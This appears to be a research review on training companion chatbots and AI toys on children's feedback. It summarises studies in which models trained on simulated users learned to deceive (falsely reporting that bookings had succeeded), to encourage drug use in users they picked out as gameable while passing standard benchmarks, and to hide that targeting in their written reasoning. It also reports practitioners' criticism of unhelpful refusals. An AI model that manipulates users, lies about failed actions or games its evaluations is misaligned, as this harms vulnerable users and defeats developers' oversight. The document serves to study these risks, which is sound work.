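Children give generous scores and tend to say yes, which makes the third claim plausible. But this shows how they treat the person or machine asking, not which of two replies they would prefer. There is also evidence against the claim. When asked whether the robot's answers were right, the pupils in the French classroom judged most of them correctly. Some older children become more sceptical than adults when a robot keeps making mistakes. A companion that asked "Was I right?" might therefore learn less sycophancy than one that asked "Did you like that?"

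Whether the claim about missed mistakes holds depends on the subject. Wen and colleagues did not test less capable raters, but a child who believes 7 + 5 is 13 will miss an error that almost any adult would catch. If she can't see the mistake, her rating can only reflect how the reply made her feel.

Adults seem to tire of constant praise. If children do too, their ratings would stop rewarding it at some point, which would limit how far a companion AI drifts toward flattery. If they don't, the ratings would not limit the drift.

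Researchers could test the claim about agreement without training a model. They could collect real mistakes that children make, write two replies to each, one that agrees and one that kindly corrects the mistake, and ask children and adults which reply they prefer. The results would show how large the bias b is for children, which was assumed in the arithmetic example.

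## A training experiment with simulated vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a language model on approval from simulated users. They wanted to know how it would treat gameable users, whose good feedback a system can win by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

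### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data, because users rarely compare two replies to the same message. Each round had five steps:

1. The model replied to simulated users, whose situations another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written in advance.
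2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", and ignored the rest.
4. KTO made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.
5. The updated model started the next round.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. No situation appeared twice in a run, so the model had to learn general habits. Nobody instructed it to manipulate anyone. Its replies varied slightly by chance, and training reinforced the ones that earned high ratings.

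### What the model learned in each setting

In the first experiments, every user was gameable.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, violence and theft | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | 2.9 → 8.3 |
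| Advice on risky actions | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views | 6.8 → 9.6 |

At first the model behaved well in almost all cases, apart from some of its advice on risky actions, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy-style conversation, a chef recovering from heroin addiction asked about taking a small dose before a critic's visit, and the trained model told him it was a great idea.

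In the booking setting, the reservation software failed every time, and users couldn't see the error message. The model learned to tell them it had booked the table, to raise doubts about the outing, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Even users who weren't gullible could be deceived, because they had no way to check whether the booking had gone through.

The setting with risky actions is the clearest case of exploitation. The users were undecided about actions such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant. Another language model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the model's reply. Users who went ahead reported a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model could therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user did.

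Williams and colleagues got similar results with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where a model could plan further ahead, but the training became unstable and the extra turns didn't significantly increase harm.

### When only 2% of users were gameable

Real users don't all reward harmful advice, so the researchers mixed two kinds of users in the therapy-style setting. Gameable users approved when the model supported their harmful habits, while the others approved of more appropriate advice. Before each reply, the model received a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

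The model learned to use this difference. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. In one, he was willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the model offered to help him do that. In the other, he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, and the model told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

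The researchers' ratings show why training favours this kind of targeting. The first two rows below use the average ratings of the original model and of a model trained only on gameable users. The third row combines them to show how a perfectly selective model would be rated.

| How the model behaves | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
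| Like the original model with everyone | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Harmfully with everyone | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Harmfully with gameable users only | 8.61 | 6.79 | 6.83 |

A model that harmed every user would get very bad ratings. But if it can tell which users are gameable, it can harm only those users, and the other users' good judgment doesn't protect them.

In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable and the cues were less obvious. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first.

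Other tests gave the model no user profile. When the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but did better after a second. When the openings were identical, it could still learn to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation, though it made more mistakes. In these two harder tests, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. A model that is unsure which kind of user it is talking to can harm people who would never have rewarded it for doing so.

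### How small a minority is enough

Williams and colleagues argue that their result needs only a small minority of users to give a thumbs-up to advice like this, so it could hold even if almost everyone else would not. They suggest that some users might do so because people like to hear their views confirmed, often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and can't always see what the chatbot has done. A few may also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

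In a blog post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers add that the number of users whose feedback can be gamed probably matters more than their share. A language model can talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. Similarly, if 2% of a million users give feedback that can be gamed, the model has 20,000 such people to learn from, which may be plenty.

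This argument is persuasive for a very large service, but the share still matters if a developer trains on a fixed sample. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, 2% is 100 conversations and 0.1% is five. The experiments show targeting at 2%, but they don't show how few examples would produce it.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information. This supports the general point that a little feedback can have a large effect. But those users were trying to corrupt the model, whereas a gameable user just likes the reply.

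### Why ordinary checks missed the harm

After training with 2% gameable users, the model's average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the rest. The overall average rose from 6.74 to 7.13, and about nine-tenths of that rise came from the other users, whom the model treated well. A developer watching the overall average would think the product was improving.

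Reading a sample of conversations might not help much either. If a model harms 2% of its users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Williams and colleagues also ran three standard tests, in which lower scores are better. The first measures how much a model's factual accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its opinion of a piece of work changes when the user says, for example, that they like it. The third measures how often the model produces toxic text when it completes a sentence.

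| Model | Sycophancy about facts | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-style talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on every test. The test questions contained no hint that the user was gameable, so they never triggered the harmful behaviour. In a discussion under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse if every question included such a hint. This suggests that developers could improve the tests simply by adding hints, but they would have to know which ones to add, and few would think to include a user's favourite colour.

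A model's written reasoning could also mislead a developer. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. It rarely wrote openly about exploiting someone. The researchers needed an unusually insistent prompt to get detailed reasons, and those reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

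The way the experiment measured harm may have exaggerated the difference between the two groups. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that judged the conversations, counted encouragement of milder habits such as overspending as harmful only if it also had evidence that the user was gullible. This can't explain the whole difference, because targeting also appeared when the profiles mentioned only colours.

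### Safety data and a judging model

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training, using two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. This reduced harm only slightly, and only in some cases, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training material. The remedy also backfired, because the model trained this way scored much better on the standard tests, as the table shows, which made a harmful model look safer than the original.

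For their other remedy, they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that added the removed conversations to the thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed for two reasons.

In therapy-style talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of the therapy-style training it removed almost all of them. The model still became harmful because it learned from the mild cases that the judge missed. If slightly indulgent replies are consistently rewarded more than firm ones, training can make the model more indulgent than any example it has seen.

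In the other two settings, the judge missed too much. It stopped the booking model from lying about reservations, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried about the subtitles. The filtered model said that subtitles could be tiring and suggested she might start with a shorter film. It never mentioned that the ticket software had failed. The researchers had told the judge that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still let such replies through. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole.

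The same judge might be more useful for checking replies before users see them. In the therapy-style and political settings, it could have blocked most of the harmful replies even though it couldn't stop the model from learning to write them. It would have been less effective in the booking-help and risky-action settings, where the harm was harder to recognise.

### Evidence from newer models and real users

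Searches up to December 2026 found no independent replication of the training experiment. The closest recent study gave models a hidden goal instead of training them on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen did so, and 12 used the customer's distress or money problems as leverage. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in at most 2.1% of replies.

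Nine openly available models exploited some vulnerabilities more than others. After adjusting for how the models behaved without a goal, exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers said money was tight than when they said it wasn't. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who said they didn't understand the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who said they did. This weakens the assumption that models automatically take advantage of naive users, though training on feedback could still teach them to.

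Jiang and colleagues also tested whether software could spot the exploitation. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, which helps explain why a general-purpose judge is a poor filter. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% but did worse on types of vulnerability missing from their training data. A developer who wanted to protect children would therefore need to train a detector on examples involving children.

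*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports evidence from real users of public chatbots. The chatbots' developers built models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up or continue talking. The predictions broadly agreed with the developers' usual reward model, but the developers found them unsuitable for direct training. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and warm goodbyes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to favour flattery. Users also seldom rewarded useful clarifying questions. The developers now use the predictions only as extra scores when ranking possible replies. This should weaken the incentive to please users without removing it, and the report doesn't show whether vulnerable users are safer.

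Better tests for manipulation are also appearing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and actions change. Such tests could catch harm that a sycophancy score misses, but they would still miss targeted manipulation if no participant gave the model the cue that triggers it.

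### From simulated adults to children

Williams and colleagues did not simulate children. Their template for users in the therapy-style setting asked for an occupation and a relationship status. Language models produced all the feedback, following the researchers' instructions about what to reward. In the overspending conversations, for example, the instructions for a gameable user said that the person would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds to such feedback, but not whether real people give it. The researchers also call parts of the setup unrealistic, such as software that always fails and risky actions that consistently lead to better ratings.

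A child's spelling, favourite topics and stated age could all act as cues, and a model could learn to use them without anyone labelling them. But they would show that the user is a child, which doesn't necessarily mean that she is gameable. Suppose q is the chance that a particular user will reward a harmful reply as the gameable users did. By the ratings above, harmful advice earns more than sensible advice if

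q(8.61 − 4.30) > (1 − q)(6.79 − 1.42)

So q has to be above about 55%. If only 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise q that far. For instance, 61% of gameable users might spell like young children, compared with 1% of the rest.

A milder reply needs much weaker evidence. If offering one more story at bedtime gains 1 point with gameable users and loses only 0.25 with the others, it has a positive expected gain once q is above 20%.

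| Share of users who are gameable | How much more common the cue must be for seriously harmful advice to pay | The same for one more story |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61 times | 12 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | No cue needed |

A companion AI with a memory can also combine cues. If two independent cues are each eight times as common among gameable users as among other users, the pair is 64 times as common. In a product used only by children, childish spelling would do little to help identify gameable users, but a record of how often a girl says she is lonely might help more.

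The simulated users were more consistent than children are likely to be. They always rewarded support for the harmful action they were leaning towards, whereas young children's choices are often partly arbitrary. Even if a companion recognised a particular girl perfectly, it wouldn't gain from giving her seriously harmful advice if she rewarded it only half the time, though it would still gain from telling her one more story. Children's inconsistency may therefore protect them better from extreme advice than from everyday indulgence.

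Children's suggestibility doesn't show that they would reward advice that harms them. Researchers could make the simulated users more realistic by basing them on children's choices between harmless replies, such as another story or a kind goodnight.

The booking result is easier to apply to children because it doesn't require them to be unusually gullible. If a toy says it has sent a girl's message to her grandmother, she can't see whether it has. She will probably be happier with "I sent it!" than with "It didn't work", so a toy that learns from her immediate reaction gets a higher reward for the lie.

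## Companion apps and AI toys that children already use

Children already use products that could learn from their feedback, though survey estimates of how many vary. In a 2026 survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, 8% of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 had ever used an AI companion (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, cited in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 72% of US teenagers had tried one and 52% used them regularly.

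The two surveys probably counted different things. eSafety separated companion apps from general-purpose assistants, and 79% of the Australian children had used one or the other. Just over half of those users had used them for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, such as talking about their feelings or asking what to do in a situation. This group was about 43% of all the children, five times as many as had used a companion app.

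The most popular companion app was Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Five per cent of the children had used it, compared with 1 per cent for Chai and less than half a per cent each for Chub AI and Nomi.

Searches up to December 2026 found no survey of how many children use AI toys. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 chatbot toys were on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

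### How Chai rewarded conversation

Chai Research has published an unusually detailed account of rewarding a companion for keeping people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on the company's app, where chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The experiments used three signals: whether the user kept writing, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and a rating of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

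To use the first signal, the researchers labelled the last one or few replies in each conversation as not engaging and all the earlier ones as engaging. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages. They then trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The language model that wrote the replies did not change.

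This way of labelling counts against any reply that ends a conversation. "Goodnight, sleep well" gets a 0 however kind it is, while "Don't you want to know what the dragon did next?" gets a 1 if the child stays. Suppose that at bedtime a chatbot writes a line like the second one time in ten, and the reward model always prefers it. The chance that at least one of four candidates is such a line is

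1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

With 16 candidates, it would be 81%. Irvine and colleagues found that 16 candidates made conversations about 14% longer than four did, but they kept to four because using 16 cost more and slowed replies. Choosing among four candidates can make a type of reply at most four times as common, so it changes a chatbot less than full training might.

The researchers compared three reward models with no reward model over 30 days, giving each version a separate group of new users.

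| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in requests for another reply | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last version would raise that to 13. The margins of error for the last column are about 4.5 percentage points, so the second and third versions may be equally good at bringing people back.

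The version that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest people, so conversation length was a poor guide even to the company's own commercial goal. Length also depended on more than the content of the replies, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, so the ratings showed much the same ceiling effect as children's smiley-face scores. Most of the useful information was in the rare low ratings. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to predict three or more lengthened conversations by about 10%.

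Companies also have a strong incentive to collect more of this feedback. Using ten times as much data added 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times as large added five.

The paper's account of the experiments doesn't give users' ages. Irvine and colleagues also released 50 million labeled partial conversations, so if children were using the app, other developers may be training on their reactions too. The results also don't show how the chatbot's replies changed. People may have returned because the stories improved, or because the characters flattered them or made it harder to leave.

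### Which companies train on children's chats

In October 2025, eSafety required Chai, Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI to answer questions about their practices over the previous three months. All except Chub AI said they fine-tuned models on both individual users' conversations and conversations pooled across users. None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or users' self-reported ages, and Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age.

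Together, these answers make it very likely that minors' conversations helped train some of the models. But eSafety did not report how much of the training data came from minors, or whether any company excluded accounts it knew belonged to children.

A company can also train a model on conversations without rewarding it for users' approval. It might train the model to imitate good conversations, to prefer replies that kept people talking, or to avoid replies that users reported.

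| Product | What is public about its learning | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | Rewarded continued conversation, few retries and high ratings in experiments published in 2023; fine-tuned on chats in 2025 | Whether it still uses the same rewards, and how much data comes from minors |
| Character.AI | Fine-tuned on chats in 2025 | Whether it rewarded ratings, talking time or return visits, and whether it excluded minors |
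| Nomi | Fine-tuned on chats and used RLHF in 2025 | What feedback it used, and from whom |
| Chub AI | Reported no fine-tuning on users' chats | Whether the models it took from other developers had learned from minors |
| Curio's toys | Remember conversations and personalise replies | Whether children's conversations also train a shared model |

Minors' share of the feedback can differ from their share of the accounts. Chai's method produces a label for every reply, so people who talk more have more influence. If minors held 10% of accounts but each sent three times as many messages as an adult, they would supply 25% of the labels.

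The companies told eSafety that they filter their training data. Chai said it removes harmful content before training and penalises toxic replies with a "Family Friendly Score". Character.AI said it checks fine-tuning data for child sexual abuse, self-harm and pornography, and Nomi said it screens for abuse and self-harm during RLHF. eSafety did not test these claims. Even if these filters work perfectly, they would not remove flattery or pleas for the user to stay. The companies may have other measures against these that they did not mention, since eSafety asked mainly about illegal and harmful material.

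The survey also suggests that a system that learned only from what children told it would miss much of their negative feeling about it. Among children who had used a companion or assistant, 47% said it had made them feel something negative. Of those, 4% said they told it so every time, 6% most of the time and 35% some of the time.

Many children also use general-purpose assistants as companions. According to Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*, six leading developers all train on users' chats by default. This does not show how they use children's approval.

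### Character.AI's disclosures and the sale of its data

Character.AI's own training documentation acknowledges that it trains on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information, as Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out. Only users in the UK and the European Economic Area can opt out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*

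In 2025, Character.AI had a separate version for under-18s, with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour of use. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reports that the company decided that October to restrict minors further. By early 2026, Character.AI had introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat from its under-18 version there, according to eSafety. Chai began charging for chat in Australia, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. These changes should reduce new feedback from children, but they don't undo what models have already learned.

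Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its plan to sell its assets led to a court dispute over children's data. State attorneys general say the company's user data covers more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

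The company says its privacy policy already allows the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reported on 2 December.

The case could eventually show what data the models were trained on. Jones cites state filings in which Character.AI reportedly told a prospective buyer that it had recorded the source of each model's training data and which consents applied. The public can't see those records. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Even if a court agrees, that would show only that children's words were in the training data, not that the company rewarded the model for pleasing them.

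### An audit of how companions respond over time

Chu and colleagues tried to work out chatbots' policies from about 47,000 messages and replies. They sorted users' messages into five kinds, including distress with an external cause, internal distress such as anxiety, and requests for help. They sorted replies into seven kinds, including advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a user's beliefs.

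They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain a system's behaviour. The estimated policy follows the same softmax rule as the joke-telling toy, with Q as the estimated long-term value of giving one type of reply to one type of message. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not reveal the reward a company used in training. On new conversations, the estimated policies' predictions were on average almost the same as those from simply counting how often each type of reply followed each type of message.

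The three chatbots responded differently when people expressed internal distress. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, tended to give advice, while the companion app Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI's replies were more varied, probably because the data combined 112 characters.

Only GPT-4.1's data covered repeated use over several weeks. In a controlled study, 110 people talked to it weekly for four weeks, and it could remember earlier sessions. Among its replies to internal distress, the share that were follow-up questions fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The share of replies that set boundaries, challenged the user or recommended other help rose by nearly 4 points a week, though few of these challenged what the user had said.

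An indulgent companion would be unlikely to send people elsewhere, so this isn't a straightforward drift towards indulgence. The chatbot's memory of earlier sessions is a more plausible cause than feedback training, which is unlikely because the study wasn't designed to retrain GPT-4.1 on participants' reactions. A companion can evidently change over weeks of use without learning from rewards, so a change in its behaviour alone can't show that users' feedback caused it.

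The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is fairly good. A language model labelled the messages and replies, and it agreed with two human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. The decline in questions also appeared when a second language model did the labelling and when the researchers held the mix of users' messages constant. However, people may still have changed how deeply they discussed their problems.

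The evidence about companion apps is weaker and comes from 98 Character.AI and 47 Replika conversations that users donated. Chu and colleagues treat most differences between groups of users as exploratory, including signs that people with a strong bond to GPT-4.1 got more warmth and less advice when they asked for help. They split each chatbot's users into three age groups, not into minors and adults, so these comparisons can't show how the chatbots treat children.

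### AI toys in tests and in children's hands

In November 2026, the BBC asked an AI teddy bear marketed for three-year-olds how babies were made. It apparently misheard the question and replied, "I can't help with killing you", according to TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that nobody could find out who makes the toy. Parents therefore have no company to ask whether it stores their children's speech or trains on it.

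TechRadar also cites 2025 tests of three toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. All three told testers where to find potentially dangerous objects such as knives and matches. One, since withdrawn from sale, also discussed sexual topics in depth. One manufacturer says the industry is effectively unregulated.

UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes how University of Washington researchers watched eight children aged six to eleven play with three AI toys made by Curio over two sessions. At first the children were curious, asking the toys their names and tickling their toes to see if they would react. They were delighted when one toy said its favourite number was seven.

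But the toys often failed to answer more complicated questions, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children began calling the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean. Eight children are too few to show how common such reactions are, but their feedback was less uniformly generous than smiley-face scores might lead a designer to expect.

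Chai's first signal would have wrongly counted much of this behaviour as engagement. A child who repeats an unanswered question or insults the toy is still sending messages, so the toy's earlier replies count as engaging. A toy trained on this signal could learn to provoke her. Return visits might be a better signal at home, but the researchers in this study arranged both sessions, so the children's return did not mean that they liked the toys.

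### Bad behaviour and its causes

None of these tests shows that children's feedback caused the harmful replies. A toy may give such replies because it misheard a question, runs on a language model built for adults, or has weak filters. Some bad behaviour comes from a company's written rules rather than from children's feedback. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) describes a Reuters investigation that uncovered an internal Meta policy allowing its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors.

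Even behaviour that would increase engagement may not come from training for engagement. Chu and colleagues cite earlier research that documented chatbots using emotional tactics as people ended their sessions. Chai's first signal would reward such tactics when they worked, but a chatbot could also have learned them from fiction or been instructed to use them.

Chai's experiment could almost have identified the cause, because some users got replies chosen by a reward model and others used the same chatbot without one. But the researchers measured how long people talked and whether they returned, not what the chatbot did to keep them. A company could use stored conversations to compare the replies each version would give, without exposing children to either. It would need a reward model trained on feedback from users it knew to be minors, and specialists to judge the replies without knowing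 which version produced them. If the version with the reward model flattered children more or pleaded with them to stay, their feedback would be the likely cause.

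## Proposals for using, replacing or barring children's feedback

A developer who finds that children's feedback is making a companion AI worse can correct the feedback and keep children as judges. The alternatives, which all remove children as judges, are to have adults judge the companion, train it on examples of good replies, or stop training on children's data.

### Correcting children's feedback

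The case for listening to children rests partly on their rights. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. In its *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* (2021), UNICEF likewise asks that children take part in designing AI. Children also notice faults that adults may miss, as when they complained that Curio's toys didn't listen.

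A developer can take "due weight" literally. If a child's verdicts are correct with probability p, and different children make their mistakes independently, the standard statistical rule is to count each verdict with

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

A child who is right 91% of the time gets a weight of 2.31, and a child who guesses gets 0. A child who is right only 28% of the time gets −0.94, so her verdict counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Suppose one child who is right 91% of the time tells the French robot that its answer is right, and two who are right 28% of the time say it is wrong. An unweighted vote would reject the answer by two to one. The weighted total is 2.31 + 0.94 + 0.94 = 4.2 in the answer's favour, which makes it 98.5% likely to be right if it was equally likely to be right or wrong before the children responded.

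The developer has to know p, though, and can estimate it only to within about 0.22 either way from 15 rounds of French. Asking a hundred questions with known answers would narrow this to about 0.09, but that is a long quiz for a toy to give. Questions of taste have no known answers, so a developer could instead repeat them and give more weight to children who answer consistently, but those children's answers may still be biased.

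For example, suppose half the children choose "Brilliant!" over "Nearly, count again" 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 40% of the time. If every choice counts equally, "Brilliant!" gets 65% of the choices. If the developer treats the first group as 90% reliable and the second as 60% reliable, the first group's choices count more than five times as much, and the weighted share for "Brilliant!" rises to 82%.

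Measuring the bias itself would be better. The developer could write pairs of equally good replies, one plain and one with added praise. If children choose the reply with praise 88% of the time, praise adds about 2 points to a reply's score. Subtracting those 2 points in the example of 7 + 5 moves "Brilliant!" from 0.61 ahead to 1.39 behind, where it would be without the bias. This works only if praise influences every child about equally on every question. An adult also has to decide that the paired replies are equally good. The subtraction also treats all enjoyment of praise as a mistake, although some encouragement is good for children.

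Side-by-side choices need the same correction, since they remove the ceiling on smiley-face scores but not the liking for the pleasing reply.

A simpler safeguard is to limit what children's feedback can change. The feedback might set a story's theme, voice and length, while adults decide whether the companion corrects mistakes and how it says goodbye. A robot that chooses from a library of picture books can't learn to tell a story outside that library, however much a child would like it. A language model is harder to restrict because it writes its own sentences. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, their model learned from the milder ones that the filter missed.

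Giving a child's views due weight, as Article 12 requires, doesn't mean obeying them, which weakens the objection that these proposals override her. A more serious problem with the objection is that a child who glances away from a toy hasn't expressed a view about it. Companies that appeal to her right to be heard should at least tell her that her reactions will change the toy.

### Letting parents and specialists judge

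Adults can recognise harm that a child would enjoy or overlook. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed child-safety practitioners a scenario in which a 14-year-old asks a chatbot for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. The child would probably have given a thumbs-up to one reply, which helped with the gift and ignored the age gap.

Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, who work with vulnerable people aged 8 to 18. The researchers had a language model draft 100 scenarios based on documented harms such as abuse and bullying, and kept 12. They collected two real chatbot replies to each scenario. Every practitioner read two or three pairs and judged whether each reply left the child better or worse off.

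The practitioners often criticised refusals, which many safety tests count as successes. A child who finally asks for help and gets none may conclude that nobody will help her. The practitioners also disliked long replies and advice given before asking about the child's situation. They preferred replies that acknowledged her feelings, pointed out risks and directed her to a person she could trust.

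When a chatbot told a child to talk to her mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous in the circumstances and another endorsed it. The practitioners also disagreed about how specific a chatbot's advice should be.

An earlier study, *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), used 253 real chat logs donated by 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. The researchers picked eight excerpts, tested the interview on five experts, then interviewed eight parents and 13 other experts, usually for two to three hours. Each person in the main study commented aloud on four assigned excerpts. The experts had a degree or work experience in developmental psychology, and parents who met that standard counted as experts.

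Twelve participants thought romantic role-play could be acceptable for teenagers within limits, such as a suitable age and no explicit content. Six others thought it was never acceptable under 18. Both groups included parents and experts, so a developer can't settle the matter by consulting only parents or only experts.

Parents and experts differed in what they counted as a warning sign. Parents tended to call a conversation high-risk after a single mention of suicide or a single flirtation. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. They wanted companies to alert parents only in a crisis, because teenagers who feel watched may stop confiding. Many parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying.

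A reward model that scores one reply at a time can learn the parents' kind of judgement but not the experts'. If a girl gets 50 replies a day, a parent can label 350 replies from a week of her chats, but an expert can label only one week-long pattern.

Neither study measured how often the judges agreed or trained a model on their judgements. Practitioners are also expensive. Cha and colleagues paid each one $75 for an interview that covered two or three pairs, or at least $25 a pair. At that price, 10,000 comparisons would cost $250,000, although labelling without an interview should be quicker and cheaper.

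Parents also have interests of their own. Some in Yu's study worried about characters that contradicted their family's values, and Cha and colleagues point out that a parent who monitors a child may be the person harming her. A developer could respond by having specialists decide what is safe, letting parents choose topics, and making the child's reactions part of the reward, as they were for the storytelling robot Tega.

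Asking children directly also leaves gaps. Cha and colleagues cite research showing that requiring parental consent tends to exclude the young people at highest risk, and that children may withhold sensitive information when they can't be sure it will stay confidential.

### Adult raters and the taste for comfort

Ordinary adult raters, who supply most of the judgements for RLHF, may share children's weakness for replies that validate a user's feelings. In the position paper *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) argue that adults reward such replies. They think these replies do little harm to adults, who already know how to manage their emotions, but deprive young people of practice in managing theirs.

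Jiao and colleagues give the example of an anxious teenager who draws a catastrophic conclusion about her peers. Reply A is sympathetic but leaves the conclusion alone, while reply B is a question about her evidence for it. They say adult raters choose A because it feels kinder and because the raters never see whether she has learned to cope six months later. If so, replacing child raters with adults would not remove the bias toward replies that feel kinder.

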